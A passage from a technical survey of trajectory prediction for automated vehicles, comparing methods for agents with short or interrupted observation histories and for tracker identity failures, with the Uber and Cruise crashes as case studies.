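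Distillation alone helped much less on road traffic. When Zhou and colleagues applied Monti and colleagues' method to DeMo, the final error with ten observed steps was 1.307 m, compared with 1.318 m for the separate model. Ten steps of a car's track may already contain most of what the student could learn from the teacher.

Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting to Observation Length of Trajectory Prediction via Contrastive Learning* that existing architectures can already handle different observation lengths without extra components. They use contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for related inputs, here histories of different lengths, and different features for unrelated ones. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the contrastive method reduced DeMo's final error with ten steps of history to 1.258 m.

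POP, an early method for road traffic, combined distillation with practice in reconstructing the past. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Driving Safety with POP*, trained it in three stages:

1. Take a QCNet model trained on complete histories as the teacher.
2. Delete random parts of the histories and train a network to reconstruct them while it also predicts the future.
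3. Freeze the teacher and train the student to match its internal features, still with random parts of the history missing.

The table gives minADE₆ and minFDE₆ on Argoverse 2:

| Observed steps | QCNet | POP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.28 / 7.52 m | 2.24 / 4.16 m |
| 30 | 1.54 / 3.13 m | 0.92 / 1.70 m |
| 50 | 0.72 / 1.25 m | 0.79 / 1.45 m |

Reconstruction brought most of the improvement. Without the distillation stage, the final error with ten steps still fell to 4.27 m. The final error on complete histories rose by 16%, but a system could avoid this by keeping the original QCNet for agents with full tracks.

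POP's errors can't be compared with those of later methods. Zhou and colleagues report a final error of 1.526 m for an unmodified QCNet with ten steps, while Wang and colleagues report 7.52 m. Their results agree to within a centimetre on complete histories, so the tests must treat missing steps differently.

Wang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, comparing the predictor HiVT with a version of POP based on it. The newer methods below lack such a test. Collisions, not counting those from behind, fell from 21 with HiVT to 17 with POP. This is a 19% reduction, though they report it as 25%, and the numbers are small.

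Changing the planner reduced collisions more than changing the predictor did. In the 91 scenarios with the most interaction, the planner using HiVT had seven collisions when it checked only each vehicle's most likely path, and two when it checked the three most likely. With POP, it had five and one. When a vehicle has just come into view and its intentions are unclear, planning around several possible paths may therefore matter more than using a better predictor.

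### Recovering the missing history in steps

The methods above make a network go straight from the features of a short history to those of a complete one. Zhou and colleagues' Progressive Retrospective Framework (PRF) divides this into smaller steps. It fits between the encoder and decoder of an existing predictor and consists of a chain of units. For Argoverse 2 there are four, and each extends the history by one second:

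$$10 \rightarrow 20 \rightarrow 30 \rightarrow 40 \rightarrow 50 \text{ steps}$$

A scene observed for one second passes through all four units, while one observed for four seconds passes through only the last. If the length falls between whole seconds, the program drops the oldest positions, so 32 steps become 30. Zhou and colleagues don't define what to do with fewer than ten steps, which is all there is in the first second after a car appears.

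The units work on features, the lists of numbers with which the encoder describes each agent. Each unit first uses attention to combine the agents' features with the map, and then calculates

$$\tilde{F}^{\,v-1}=g^v\odot F^v+F_r^v$$

Here $v$ is the number of seconds still missing, $F^v$ is the feature of the short history, and $\tilde{F}^{\,v-1}$ is the estimated feature of a history one second longer. The gate $g^v$ holds one number between zero and one for each entry of the feature, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The residual $F_r^v$ is what the missing second would have added.

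Suppose part of a feature is (0.8, −0.4, 1.2), the gate is (0.9, 0.5, 0.95) and the residual is (0.1, 0, 0.3). Multiplying the feature by the gate entry by entry and then adding the residual gives (0.82, −0.2, 1.44). The gate keeps most of the first and last entries and halves the middle one, and the residual adds a little to the first and last. The unit therefore needs to learn only how the feature changes over one second, rather than the whole feature.

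During training, the program has the complete track, so it can encode the longer history and penalise the difference between the true and estimated features. A second module reconstructs the ten missing positions from the estimated feature. It proposes several past paths before refining them, because a car now driving straight may have come along the same road or turned into it. This reconstruction serves only to improve the features, so the program switches it off in use and it causes no delay.

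PRF also gets more training examples from each recording. Normally each Argoverse 2 scenario provides only the example in the first row below. PRF can learn from short histories, so Zhou and colleagues add the other three, in which the forecast starts earlier:

| History | Future | Units trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 51–110 | All four |
| 1–40 | 41–100 | 10→20, 20→30, 30→40 |
| 1–30 | 31–90 | 10→20, 20→30 |
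| 1–20 | 21–80 | 10→20 |

They call these rolling-start samples. The unit with the least information to work from, 10→20, gets the most examples.

With DeMo and ten steps of history, PRF has a minADE₆ of 0.617 m and a minFDE₆ of 1.183 m, which is better than the original DeMo with all fifty steps. PRF also improves the forecasts from complete histories, to 0.596 m and 1.142 m. It is more accurate at every history length, but its final error is still 0.041 m higher with one second of history than with five, almost the same as the 0.040 m difference with separate models.

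The stepwise design accounts for less of the improvement than the extra training examples do:

| Version of PRF | minFDE₆, 10 steps | minFDE₆, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jump to 50 steps, no rolling-start samples | 1.275 m | 1.222 m |
| Stepwise, no rolling-start samples | 1.241 m | 1.208 m |
| Stepwise, with rolling-start samples | 1.183 m | 1.142 m |

Working in steps reduces the final error with ten steps by 0.034 m, and the extra examples reduce it by another 0.058 m. Without the extra examples, PRF's final error is only 0.017 m lower than Qiu and colleagues' contrastive method's, and its average error is slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues don't report how rival methods perform with similar examples.

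Each unit adds about 0.03 seconds. On a powerful desktop graphics card, a forecast takes 0.140 seconds with a complete history and 0.268 seconds with ten steps of history. Forecasts are therefore slowest when an agent has just appeared, which may be when the planner has least time to react. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 m in the extra 0.128 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues' examples of failures with ten steps include U-turns, a compound turn and a merge from a slip road. They point out that these are difficult even with complete histories.

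### Rebuilding the past explicitly

TaPD fills in the missing positions themselves and gives the predictor a full-length track. Fan and colleagues train it in three stages:

1. Train a forecaster on all five lengths, with separate normalisation as described above. The features for each length also have to match those for the next longer one. The weight of this requirement rises gradually from zero to one, so the network first learns to predict and then to align its features.
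2. Train a separate network to reconstruct the missing past from the short track and the map.
3. Freeze the reconstruction network and continue training the forecaster on the completed tracks.

Keeping the stages separate prevents early, poor reconstructions from distorting what the forecaster learns about real motion. The table shows what each part contributes when only ten steps are available:

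| Version | minADE₆ | minFDE₆ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for ten steps | 0.675 m | 1.318 m |
| One model for all lengths | 0.650 m | 1.289 m |
| With matching of features | 0.621 m | 1.216 m |
| With the rebuilt past (complete TaPD) | 0.617 m | 1.203 m |

Explicit reconstruction, TaPD's distinctive feature, reduces the final error by only 0.013 m. The reconstructed past is also uncertain. With ten steps, the best of the network's six reconstructions is off by 0.38 m on average. The reconstruction adds no evidence, because the network derives it from the short track, the neighbours and the map, which are already inputs to the forecaster.

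With ten steps, the complete TaPD system takes 88.6 milliseconds, compared with 23.4 for a separate DeMo model, and it has twice as many parameters as that model. Nearly all of the added time must come from reconstruction, since TaPD takes no longer than DeMo when the history is complete. Most users would do better to keep the forecaster from stage 1 and leave out the reconstruction.

TaPD's results don't independently confirm PRF's. Three researchers worked on both, and the two papers give identical errors for the older methods on DeMo.

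### Carrying information forward

An automated vehicle makes a new forecast several times a second, but all the methods so far start afresh each time. SHARP keeps a summary of the scene instead. Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, divide the observations into windows of one second. For each window, the model does the following:

1. It encodes the new positions and the nearby map.
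2. It uses attention to add information from its summary of the previous windows. If an entry in the summary belongs to the same agent, a learned number increases its score.
3. It looks at the surroundings of the endpoints it predicted last time, since these are places the target may be heading for.
4. It makes a new forecast, refines it with the help of the previous one, and stores the updated summary.

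If two entries in the summary have equal scores, each gets half the weight. If step 2 then adds 2 to the score of the entry for the same car, that entry's share rises to 88%. Matching entries to cars relies on the tracker, but removing 80% of the matches raised the final error by only 0.03 m.

A newcomer has no entry in the summary and no previous forecast. If the model always has both during training, it does badly without them, which is another form of mismatch. Prutsch and colleagues therefore make two forecasts for every training window, one with the earlier context and one from the window alone, and add their losses:

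$$\mathcal{L}_{dual}=\mathcal{L}_{stream}+\mathcal{L}_{chunk}$$

This reduced the final error with one second of history from 2.55 m to 1.48 m, and the error with five seconds rose by only 0.01 m, to 1.20 m. The same training should help any predictor that carries information from one forecast to the next.

SHARP is still less accurate for newcomers than PRF or TaPD. Its final error with one second of history is about 0.3 m higher than theirs on Argoverse 2. With half a second of history on Argoverse 1, the errors are much closer, at 0.95 m for PRF, 0.97 m for TaPD and 1.00 m for SHARP.

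SHARP's accuracy also improves unevenly as an agent stays in view. On Argoverse 2, the final error is 1.48 m after one second of observation, 1.44 m after three, 1.25 m after four and 1.20 m after five. DeMo's largest improvement comes between one and two seconds. The uneven gains suggest that SHARP's summary is more useful at some observation lengths than at others.

SHARP's advantage is that it can use more than five seconds of history. In a test of predictions three seconds ahead, made eight seconds into the recording, its final error was 0.75 m with four seconds of history and 0.48 m with eight.

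Such comparisons are valid only between forecasts made at the same point in the recording. With the same one second of history and six-second horizon, SHARP's final error was 1.16 m for forecasts made one second into the recording and 1.48 m for those made at five seconds, so the later part of the recordings must be harder to predict.

SHARP is also fast, because each pass handles only one second of new data. On an older graphics card than the one used for PRF, it takes 33 milliseconds to predict 16 agents and 57 milliseconds to predict 64, compared with 35 and 88 milliseconds for DeMo on the same card.

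### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods on Argoverse 2, with minADE₆ and minFDE₆ in metres. It omits POP because POP was tested differently. The extra times come from each method's own paper and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | 1 s of history | 5 s of history | Extra time for 1 s of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo, trained on full histories | 0.861 / 1.533 | 0.658 / 1.278 | None |
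| DeMo, one model per length | 0.675 / 1.318 | 0.658 / 1.278 | None, but five models |
| TaPD without rebuilding | 0.621 / 1.216 | 0.601 / 1.172 | Probably none |
| TaPD | 0.617 / 1.203 | 0.599 / 1.153 | 65 ms |
| PRF with DeMo | 0.617 / 1.183 | 0.596 / 1.142 | 128 ms |
| SHARP | 0.76 / 1.48 | 0.64 / 1.20 | Probably none |

TaPD's forecaster without the rebuilding is the best place to start for a team that already has a predictor. It needs one model, and its final error for newcomers is only 0.033 m higher than PRF's. Adding rolling-start samples might close this gap without slowing the forecast, but nobody has reported testing that combination.

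PRF makes sense if newcomers are important and enough computing time is available, as in a slow delivery robot. The complete TaPD could suit a system in which another component needs the rebuilt track, but its accuracy alone hardly justifies it. SHARP is the better choice for a vehicle that must follow dozens of agents continuously, especially if most of them stay in view for longer than five seconds. A separate model for each length is reasonable if only one or two lengths occur. POP is now mainly of historical interest, except for its closed-loop test.

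Before adopting any of them, a team should test it on scenes where agents have histories of different lengths, including newcomers with fewer than ten positions. The test plan above could be adapted for this. PRF and TaPD also assume that the missing steps come before the first observation. If a bus hides a motorcycle for a second in the middle of the window, they can use only the positions after the gap, even though the earlier positions may show that the motorcycle was about to overtake.

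## Handling gaps in the middle of a track

When a bus hides a motorcycle for a second, the tracker has positions from before and after the gap, and a predictor should be able to use both. A program can mark the steps in the gap as missing, carry an estimate of the motorcycle's state forward until the next sighting, or fill in the missing positions and treat the track as complete, much as Fan and colleagues do for a missing early history.

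### One hidden turn, three treatments

Suppose a car drives east at 5 m/s until a parked lorry hides it for two seconds. During that time it turns left through a quarter circle at the same speed, so it comes out heading north. With one position every half second, three positions are missing. The table gives positions in metres east and north of the last sighting, with the error in brackets:

| Time since last sighting | True position | Straight line between sightings | Constant velocity carried forward |
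|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.4, 0.5 | 1.6, 1.6 (1.4 m) | 2.5, 0 (0.5 m) |
| 1.0 s | 4.5, 1.9 | 3.2, 3.2 (1.9 m) | 5.0, 0 (1.9 m) |
| 1.5 s | 5.9, 3.9 | 4.8, 4.8 (1.4 m) | 7.5, 0 (4.3 m) |
| 2.0 s, visible again | 6.4, 6.4 | 6.4, 6.4 (0 m) | 10.0, 0 (7.3 m) |

The straight line cuts the corner, so it is 9 m long, while the car drove 10 m. The resulting speed of 4.5 m/s is too low, and the constant north-easterly heading is wrong by 45° at both ends of the gap. When the car reappears, a simple predictor that takes speed and heading from the last two positions would have it continue north-east, and would be 11 m off after three seconds. A second sighting half a second later, or a detector that measures heading from the car's shape, would correct the heading.

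A curve that matches the car's velocity at both ends of the gap is much more accurate, with an error of 0.1 m at the midpoint. But fitting it requires the velocity after the gap, which usually means waiting for that second sighting.

Suppose a car travelling east turns north while it is hidden for three time steps. Carrying its last state forward works well for half a second and then fails badly, because nothing in the data indicates the turn. If the program leaves the gap open instead, the network receives an eastward track, three missing steps and a position to the north-east. This adds no false values, and a quarter turn fits the observations. Whether the network infers that the car is now heading north depends on whether its training included similar gaps.

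Interpolation needs a position on each side of the gap, so a vehicle on the road can't interpolate before the gap ends. Until then, it can only use the mask or carry a state forward. A fair test must therefore use extrapolation whenever the gap reaches the present.

### Updating only on real measurements

Fujii, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Block RNN-based Trajectory Prediction from Incomplete Trajectory*, designed a learned way of carrying a state forward. They started from the Kalman filter and its relatives, which skip their correction step when there is no measurement and only extrapolate. Their network does the same with two LSTMs:

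$$s_t=\begin{cases}g_c(s_{t-1},z_{t-1}) & \text{if there is a measurement } z_{t-1}\\ g_i(s_{t-1}) & \text{if there is none}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state. The LSTM $g_c$ combines the old state with the new position, while $g_i$ advances the state one step without a position. A program that fills the gap would instead pass an invented position through the same LSTM as the real ones.

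Fujii and colleagues put this encoder into Social GAN and deleted between 20% and 80% of the observed positions in the ETH and UCY pedestrian data at random. The table gives the ADE over twelve future steps. The last column leaves out the HOTEL scene:

| Treatment of gaps | All five scenes | Without HOTEL |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last position | 2.10 m | 1.34 m |
| Straight line | 1.95 m | 1.29 m |
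| Two-block network | 1.82 m | 1.14 m |
| No gaps | 2.14 m | 1.02 m |

In four of the five scenes, complete histories give the best forecasts, as expected, and the two-block network avoids more than half of the error that straight-line filling adds. In HOTEL, however, the error is 6.63 m for complete histories and 4.56 m for the two-block network on histories with gaps. Because of HOTEL, complete histories appear to give the worst forecasts when all five scenes are combined.

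Pedestrian predictors usually work with the displacement from one step to the next, which a program can't calculate across a gap. Fujii and colleagues therefore used absolute positions, and this alone raised the average error on complete data by 74%. Their comparison between treatments is still useful, but the predictor would now be a poor choice for accurate prediction.

### Filling and predicting together

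*Uncovering the Missing Pattern* (Xu, Bazarjani and colleagues, 2023) presents GC-VRNN, a single network that estimates both the missing past positions and the future ones. At each step, the network builds a graph of the agents and labels each edge according to whether both agents are visible, only one is, or neither is. The label selects the weights applied to information passing along that edge, so the network can treat a hidden neighbour differently from a visible one.

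A recurrent network then carries the scene from step to step. To reduce the influence of old information, it multiplies its hidden state by

$$\Delta_t=\exp\big(-\max(0,\;W\delta_t+b)\big)$$

where $\delta_t$ grows with the number of steps since the last sighting, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. For a single agent with $W=0.2$ and $b=0$, the factor is 0.82 for a lag of one step and 0.37 for five. The Trajectron's fixed rule fades out a departed neighbour within one step, whereas GC-VRNN learns the rate from data.

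Xu and colleagues tested GC-VRNN mainly on ball games, where players leave the camera's view. Its average prediction error over ten frames was 4.28 feet (1.3 m) on basketball data with a simulated camera angle of 30°, compared with 6.10 feet for a plain LSTM. Its error in filling in missing positions was 5.39 feet, only slightly lower than the LSTM's 5.67 feet.

Learning to fill gaps improves GC-VRNN's forecast by 10% here, compared with a version that only predicts, which has an error of 4.76 feet. The improvement is 4–9% in the other three settings tested. The decay contributes 3–5%, so most of GC-VRNN's accuracy must come from the rest of the network. The paper presents joint training as essential because the prediction error rises to 13.96 feet with separate recurrent networks for filling and predicting, but that is also far worse than the version that only predicts.

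### Predicting from the last sighting

Féry (2024), in *Toward Occlusion Capable Human Trajectory Prediction*, adapted AgentFormer to people who are still hidden when the prediction is made. The adapted model, OcclusionFormer, starts each forecast at the person's last observed position instead of the current one. If a cyclist disappeared three steps ago, it first predicts three positions up to the present and then twelve future ones, using each predicted position as input for the next. Its 20 sampled paths can therefore give different current positions for the cyclist.

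Féry placed simulated obstacles in the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians, cyclists and skateboarders from above. The table covers 11,971 people who were hidden at the moment of prediction, with steps of 0.4 seconds. The last column averages the final error over all 20 paths:

| Input | minADE₂₀ | minFDE₂₀ | Mean FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tracks | 0.50 m | 0.89 m | 5.31 m |
| Gap left open, prediction from last sighting | 0.83 m | 1.29 m | 7.32 m |
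| Gap filled at constant velocity | 0.87 m | 1.18 m | 5.65 m |

Simple filling gives the lower final error, even though the model in that row had trained only on complete tracks. Féry objects that filling starts all 20 paths from one assumed position and so hides the uncertainty. This is a real drawback for a planner, but the assumed position was only 0.48 m from the true one on average, while OcclusionFormer's sampled positions were 0.83 m away.

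The simulated gaps also suited constant-velocity prediction. It placed the person in the open, where the sensor would have detected them, in only 353 cases (3%). The car that turned behind the lorry would be a much harder case.

Each additional step that the person stays hidden adds 0.09 m to OcclusionFormer's minFDE₂₀ and 0.41 m to its mean FDE. Training on tracks with gaps is important, because a copy trained only on complete tracks had a minADE₂₀ of 1.48 m instead of 0.83 m.

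Féry also gave the model a map of the hidden area and penalised it for placing hidden people outside. The share of estimated current positions inside the area rose from 88% to 98%, but minFDE₂₀ rose from 1.43 m to 1.50 m. Some predicted paths turned sharply into the hidden area, which reduced the penalty, and then continued in the wrong direction.

### Does better filling give better forecasts?

Chib and Singh's TrajImpute benchmark tests filling methods and predictors one after the other. Its easy setting removes up to four of the eight observed positions in the ETH and UCY data, and its hard setting removes four to seven. Chib and Singh compared six general methods for filling gaps in time series. SAITS, a transformer that learns by reconstructing values hidden from it, was the most accurate in nine of the ten combinations of scene and difficulty.

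They then gave the best method's output to six pedestrian predictors. These are the final errors, averaged over the five scenes:

| Predictor | Complete | Easy gaps, filled | Hard gaps, filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTern | 0.38 m | 0.43 m | 0.88 m |
| LBEBM-ET | 0.34 m | 0.38 m | 1.45 m |
| SGCN-ET | 0.36 m | 0.42 m | 1.63 m |
| EqMotion | 0.35 m | 0.58 m | 0.61 m |
| TUTR | 0.36 m | 0.73 m | 1.52 m |
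| GPGraph | 0.39 m | 0.42 m | 0.78 m |

Easy gaps add at most 0.06 m to the error of four of the six predictors. Only EqMotion and TUTR perform poorly with them, although Chib and Singh conclude that most predictors do. Hard gaps at least double the error of every predictor except EqMotion, which does almost as well with hard gaps as with easy ones.

More accurate filling doesn't reliably lead to a better forecast. With easy gaps, the filled positions were off by 2.19 m per coordinate in the HOTEL scene and by 0.19 m in UNIV, yet GraphTern's final error rose by 0.02 m in both. On the same filled HOTEL tracks, TUTR's error rose from 0.18 m to 1.66 m. The choice of predictor can therefore matter more than the choice of filling method. The benchmark can't measure how much a better filling method would help a given predictor, because the predictors were tested only on the best method's output.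 Chib and Singh give no error figures for tracks with the gaps left open, but in their illustrated examples with GraphTern, such tracks led to the worst forecasts.

*Physics-Informed Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving under Missing Observation* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that filling the gaps removes almost all of the prediction error that missing observations add on freeway data. The method uses a wavelet transform, which splits a track into coarse averages and fine differences. In the simplest case, positions of 10 m and 14 m become an average of 12 m and a half-difference of 2 m, which are enough to recover both positions exactly. A network estimates the averages and differences of the complete track from the incomplete one, then reverses the transform.

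When predicting five seconds ahead, STDAN, an earlier predictor, had a root mean squared error of 3.67 m with complete data, 8.72 m with half of the observations missing, and 3.71 m after the missing observations were reconstructed.

But the gaps were random, and the results for Liao and colleagues' own predictor suggest that such gaps remove little information. Its error after five seconds was 2.89 m with 25% of observations missing and 2.91 m with 75% missing. Freeway traffic moves steadily, so a few scattered positions may be enough to recover the rest of a track. Liao and colleagues didn't report the obvious comparison, which is filling the gaps with straight lines.

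*RMP-YOLO* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a recovery module into the encoder of a motion predictor for road traffic. The module estimates each agent's complete history from nearby agents and lanes, then adds the result to the agent's existing features. During training, the program hides 70% of the input at random and penalises errors in the recovered tracks.

Sun and colleagues found that the module made several predictors more robust as more observations went missing. It brought no clear benefit in the Waymo challenge, where the scored agents have 97% of their history on average. In a smaller training run, adding it raised minFDE from 1.310 m to 1.318 m. The module added about 1 millisecond to the running time of the predictor MTR, which takes 80 milliseconds, and 13 milliseconds to that of the smaller SIMPL, which takes 49 milliseconds. The ablation doesn't include a predictor trained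 on hidden input without the module, so the robustness may come largely from that training.

### Keeping estimates apart from observations

Filled positions can mislead a network because they look like measurements. Recent designs try to limit this. The most elaborate is UniMTD, which Yang, Shi and Zou, in *Unified Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling with Masked Trajectory Diffusion*, presented in 2025. It works as follows:

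1. Each agent has a token for every time step, whether the step is observed or missing.
2. Attention runs in one direction only. Missing tokens can draw on observed ones, but observed tokens can't draw on missing ones.
3. After each layer, a small network scores how reliable the missing tokens' features have become. The best of them become available to the other tokens in the next layer.
4. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps, turns the result into paths. It starts from the encoder's estimate instead of pure noise, so it needs five steps instead of 200.

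Yang and colleagues tested UniMTD on basketball data similar to that used for GC-VRNN. With the best of 20 generated tracks, its average error was 1.88 feet (0.6 m), compared with 4.77 feet for UniTraj, an earlier model for the same combination of tasks, and 5.81 feet for GC-VRNN. On the easiest of three sets of vehicle recordings, UniMTD's error was 13 pixels, compared with 78 for UniTraj.

The one-way attention accounts for much of the improvement. Removing it from a version that already lacked the other new components raised the basketball error from 2.92 to 4.44 feet. But the test combines gaps in the past with missing futures, so these errors don't measure forecasting accuracy alone. UniMTD takes 0.18 seconds for 11 agents, longer than the 0.1 seconds between positions in most driving data.

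*ObsBridge* trains the predictor on histories whose gaps have been filled with estimates, so that it learns to handle the errors in them. The predictor mostly receives true histories at first, but estimates gradually replace them, and after 50 of the 150 passes through the data it receives only estimates. To make the errors realistic, the researchers divided the training data into five parts and filled the gaps in each part with a network trained on the other four. A network trained on the same part would already have learned the correct answers, so its estimates would be better in training than in use.

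On T2FPV, the simulated first-person pedestrian data, *ObsBridge* has a minFDE₂₀ of 0.76 m, compared with 0.82 m for BiFlow. Filling gaps without this preparation did not help MoFlow, whose error rose from 0.89 m to 0.90 m with the correction module CoFE. Some of *ObsBridge*'s gain may come from its other inputs, such as the visibility mask. Chang and Kim address the same problem for ships, where errors in filled positions carry over into the forecast.

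In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to carrying a state forward, using a network that goes directly from camera images to a planned path. They calculated that about 30% of the agents in nuScenes give no lidar or radar return at any given moment. Their model keeps a vector for each agent it has detected and carries that vector forward in time without using the images. A separate stage produces estimates from the current images, and the model keeps whichever of the two has the higher confidence.

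This raised the detection score for hidden agents from 0 to 0.249 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced the average planning error from 0.61 m to 0.54 m. The baseline scored zero because its training labels left out hidden agents, so part of the gain comes from adding labels for them. Papais and colleagues made those labels offline by interpolating between sightings, or by extrapolating if an agent had left the sensors' view. They exclude sudden hidden manoeuvres from the benchmark, so it doesn't test how well the model would follow the car that turned behind the lorry.

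### Gaps in neighbours' tracks

These methods treat a neighbour's gap in much the same way as the target's, and none of the tests hides only the neighbours. The error that a neighbour's gap adds to the target's forecast is therefore unknown. The designs do differ in how an error in the neighbour's estimated position can reach the target:

| Method | Treatment of a hidden neighbour | How its error reaches the target's forecast |
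|---|---|---|
| Two-block network | Carries its state forward, but Social GAN's pooling still needs a current position | Through a state that drifts until the next sighting |
| GC-VRNN | Marks its edges as partly or fully hidden | Through the graph, with less weight as the gap grows |
| OcclusionFormer | Predicts onwards from its last sighting | Through predicted positions, which become input for later steps |
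| Wavelet reconstruction | Fills its track before the predictor runs | Directly, since the estimates look like measurements |
| RMP-YOLO | Estimates its track from nearby agents and lanes | Through its features, which also contain the real observations |
| UniMTD | Estimates it from visible agents | Only after the network has scored the estimate as reliable |
| *ObsBridge* | Fills its track and keeps the visibility mask | Through attention, which can take the mask into account |
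| *BeyondSight* | Keeps its vector between detections | Through a state with no new evidence to correct it |

Filling a gap in a neighbour's track from the other agents' movements can also lead the network to use the same evidence twice, which makes its forecast too confident. Suppose a taxi slows down while a cyclist near it is hidden. The network may use the taxi's braking to place the cyclist in front of it, and then use the cyclist's estimated position to predict that the taxi will stop. UniMTD's one-way attention delays this effect but doesn't rule it out, because the estimate for the cyclist can still influence the taxi's forecast in later layers.

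For a predictor that accepts a mask, the best starting point is to leave gaps unfilled and train on line-of-sight occlusion. This adds no invented positions and needs no extra network. For an agent that is still hidden, the system should carry several possible states forward and compare the result with a constant-velocity prediction, which did surprisingly well in Féry's test. If a predictor needs complete tracks, it makes sense to fill the gaps. The predictor should then train on the filled tracks, including their errors, and also receive the mask if its design can be changed to accept one.

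## Predicting when the tracker loses or confuses an agent

Every method for bridging a gap in observations relies on the tracker to match a motorcycle that comes out from behind a bus to the one that went behind it. If the tracker fails, the motorcycle can lose its history or receive another vehicle's, and a visibility mask doesn't reveal either mistake.

### How a tracker links detections

*UTM* (2023) divides the usual process into detecting objects, describing their appearance and associating identities. With each new frame, a typical tracker does the following:

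1. The detector finds the objects in the frame, and a network may describe the appearance of each one as a list of numbers.
2. The tracker moves every existing track forward to the present, usually with a Kalman filter.
3. It calculates a cost for each pair of track and detection, based on distance, overlap or difference in appearance. A limit called a gate rules out pairs that are too far apart.
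4. It chooses the pairs with the lowest total cost.
5. A detection without a partner starts a new track. A track without a partner becomes inactive. The tracker keeps moving it forward, and deletes it if no detection matches it within a set time.

Suppose two pedestrians walk towards each other at 1.25 m/s and disappear behind opposite ends of a van 5 m long. Four seconds later, one person comes out at each end, walking away from the van. They may have passed each other, or met in the middle and turned back, and their positions and directions would be the same either way. A tracker that extrapolates their motion will assign identities as if they had passed, while one that compares detections with the last observed positions will assign them as if they had turned back. Either tracker will swap the two identities in one of these cases unless it can tell the pedestrians apart by their appearance.

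Partial occlusion can also stop a tracker from recognising a returning agent. As a woman walks behind a parked car, the car hides her legs first, so the detector's box around her gets shorter. The tracker may keep shrinking its predicted box while she is hidden. If the box is 150 pixels high when she disappears and loses 10 pixels per frame, it is 50 pixels high ten frames later and overlaps poorly with her full-size box when she returns. *Modelling Ambiguous Assignments for Multi Person Tracking in Crowds* (2022) identifies this error as a cause of failures in re-identification, which is the matching of a returning agent to its old track.

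### How long to keep a hidden track

If the tracker quickly deletes the tracks of hidden agents, a hidden agent disappears from the predictor's input while it is still on the road. When it comes back into view, it has a new identity and no history, so the predictor has to treat it as a new agent.

Keeping tracks for longer avoids this but makes wrong matches more likely. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s when it disappeared and can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it could be anywhere in a 3 m stretch of road after one second. The stretch grows to 12 m after two seconds and 27 m after three, by which point it may contain several other cars. *Unifying Short and Long Term Tracking With Graph Hierarchies* (2023) attributes the growing ambiguity over long gaps to changes in appearance as well as large movements. Keeping tracks for longer also leaves ghost tracks in the scene, such as one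 that continues along the main road after its car has turned into a side street.

A longer limit is of little use if the tracker can't make the match. In *Quo Vadis*, Dendorfer, Yugay and colleagues (2022) found that the best camera-based trackers of the time bridged less than 10% of occlusions longer than three seconds. They suggest using trajectory forecasts to narrow down where a hidden person could reappear. The tracker then needs good forecasts to maintain the tracks on which those forecasts depend.

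It makes sense to use two separate time limits, one for keeping a hidden agent in the scene and another for linking a returning agent to its old history. The first can be long, since keeping an agent that has left usually causes some unnecessary caution, while dropping a cyclist who is still there can cause a collision. The second should be shorter. If two detections fit the old track about equally well, a short but correct history is safer than a long one that may belong to someone else. The program must then remove the hidden estimate once a plausible candidate appears, or the predictor will receive two tracks for one cyclist.

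### Two failures on the road

In March 2018 an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), continued to track her until the crash. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

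| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
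| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but only the last prediction put her fully in the car's path. Missing history was partly responsible, but even when a classification lasted long enough for the system to use some history, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

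Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also differed in other ways, so the simulation doesn't show what keeping the history alone would have achieved. Prediction also wasn't the only failure, since the system delayed its response for one second after recognising the emergency, and the operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before impact.

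On 23 March 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car had first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus pulled out into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow, so the car braked too late.

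The recall covered 300 units of the driving system. Cruise traced the fault to software released in January 2023 and installed an update two days after the collision. The company determined that the update fixed the problem but didn't explain how in its report.

Uber's software discarded observations that would have shown steady movement across the road. Cruise's software relied on an estimate for the hidden part of the bus even though the visible part was slowing down. A predictor should therefore store an object's past positions separately from its classification, and check any estimate for a hidden object against visible objects that move with it.

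### HiMAP: recovering a history without identities

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAP*, designed a predictor for cases where detections are available but their identities are not. It needs a detailed road map and a list of the objects detected in each past frame, but no record of which detections belong together. It works as follows:

1. The network encodes each lane segment and each detection. Like QCNet, on which HiMAP is based, it describes them in a way that doesn't depend on the target's present position, so it can reuse the encodings in later forecasts.
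2. For each past frame, every lane segment collects information from the detections near it. The result is an occupancy map, which represents where the traffic was but not who was where.
3. A recurrent network summarises all the occupancy maps. The target's current state, including its position, velocity and heading, draws on this summary to form a query.
4. The query attends to the most recent occupancy map, then to the one before it, and so on. At each step the network updates the query and estimates where the target was.
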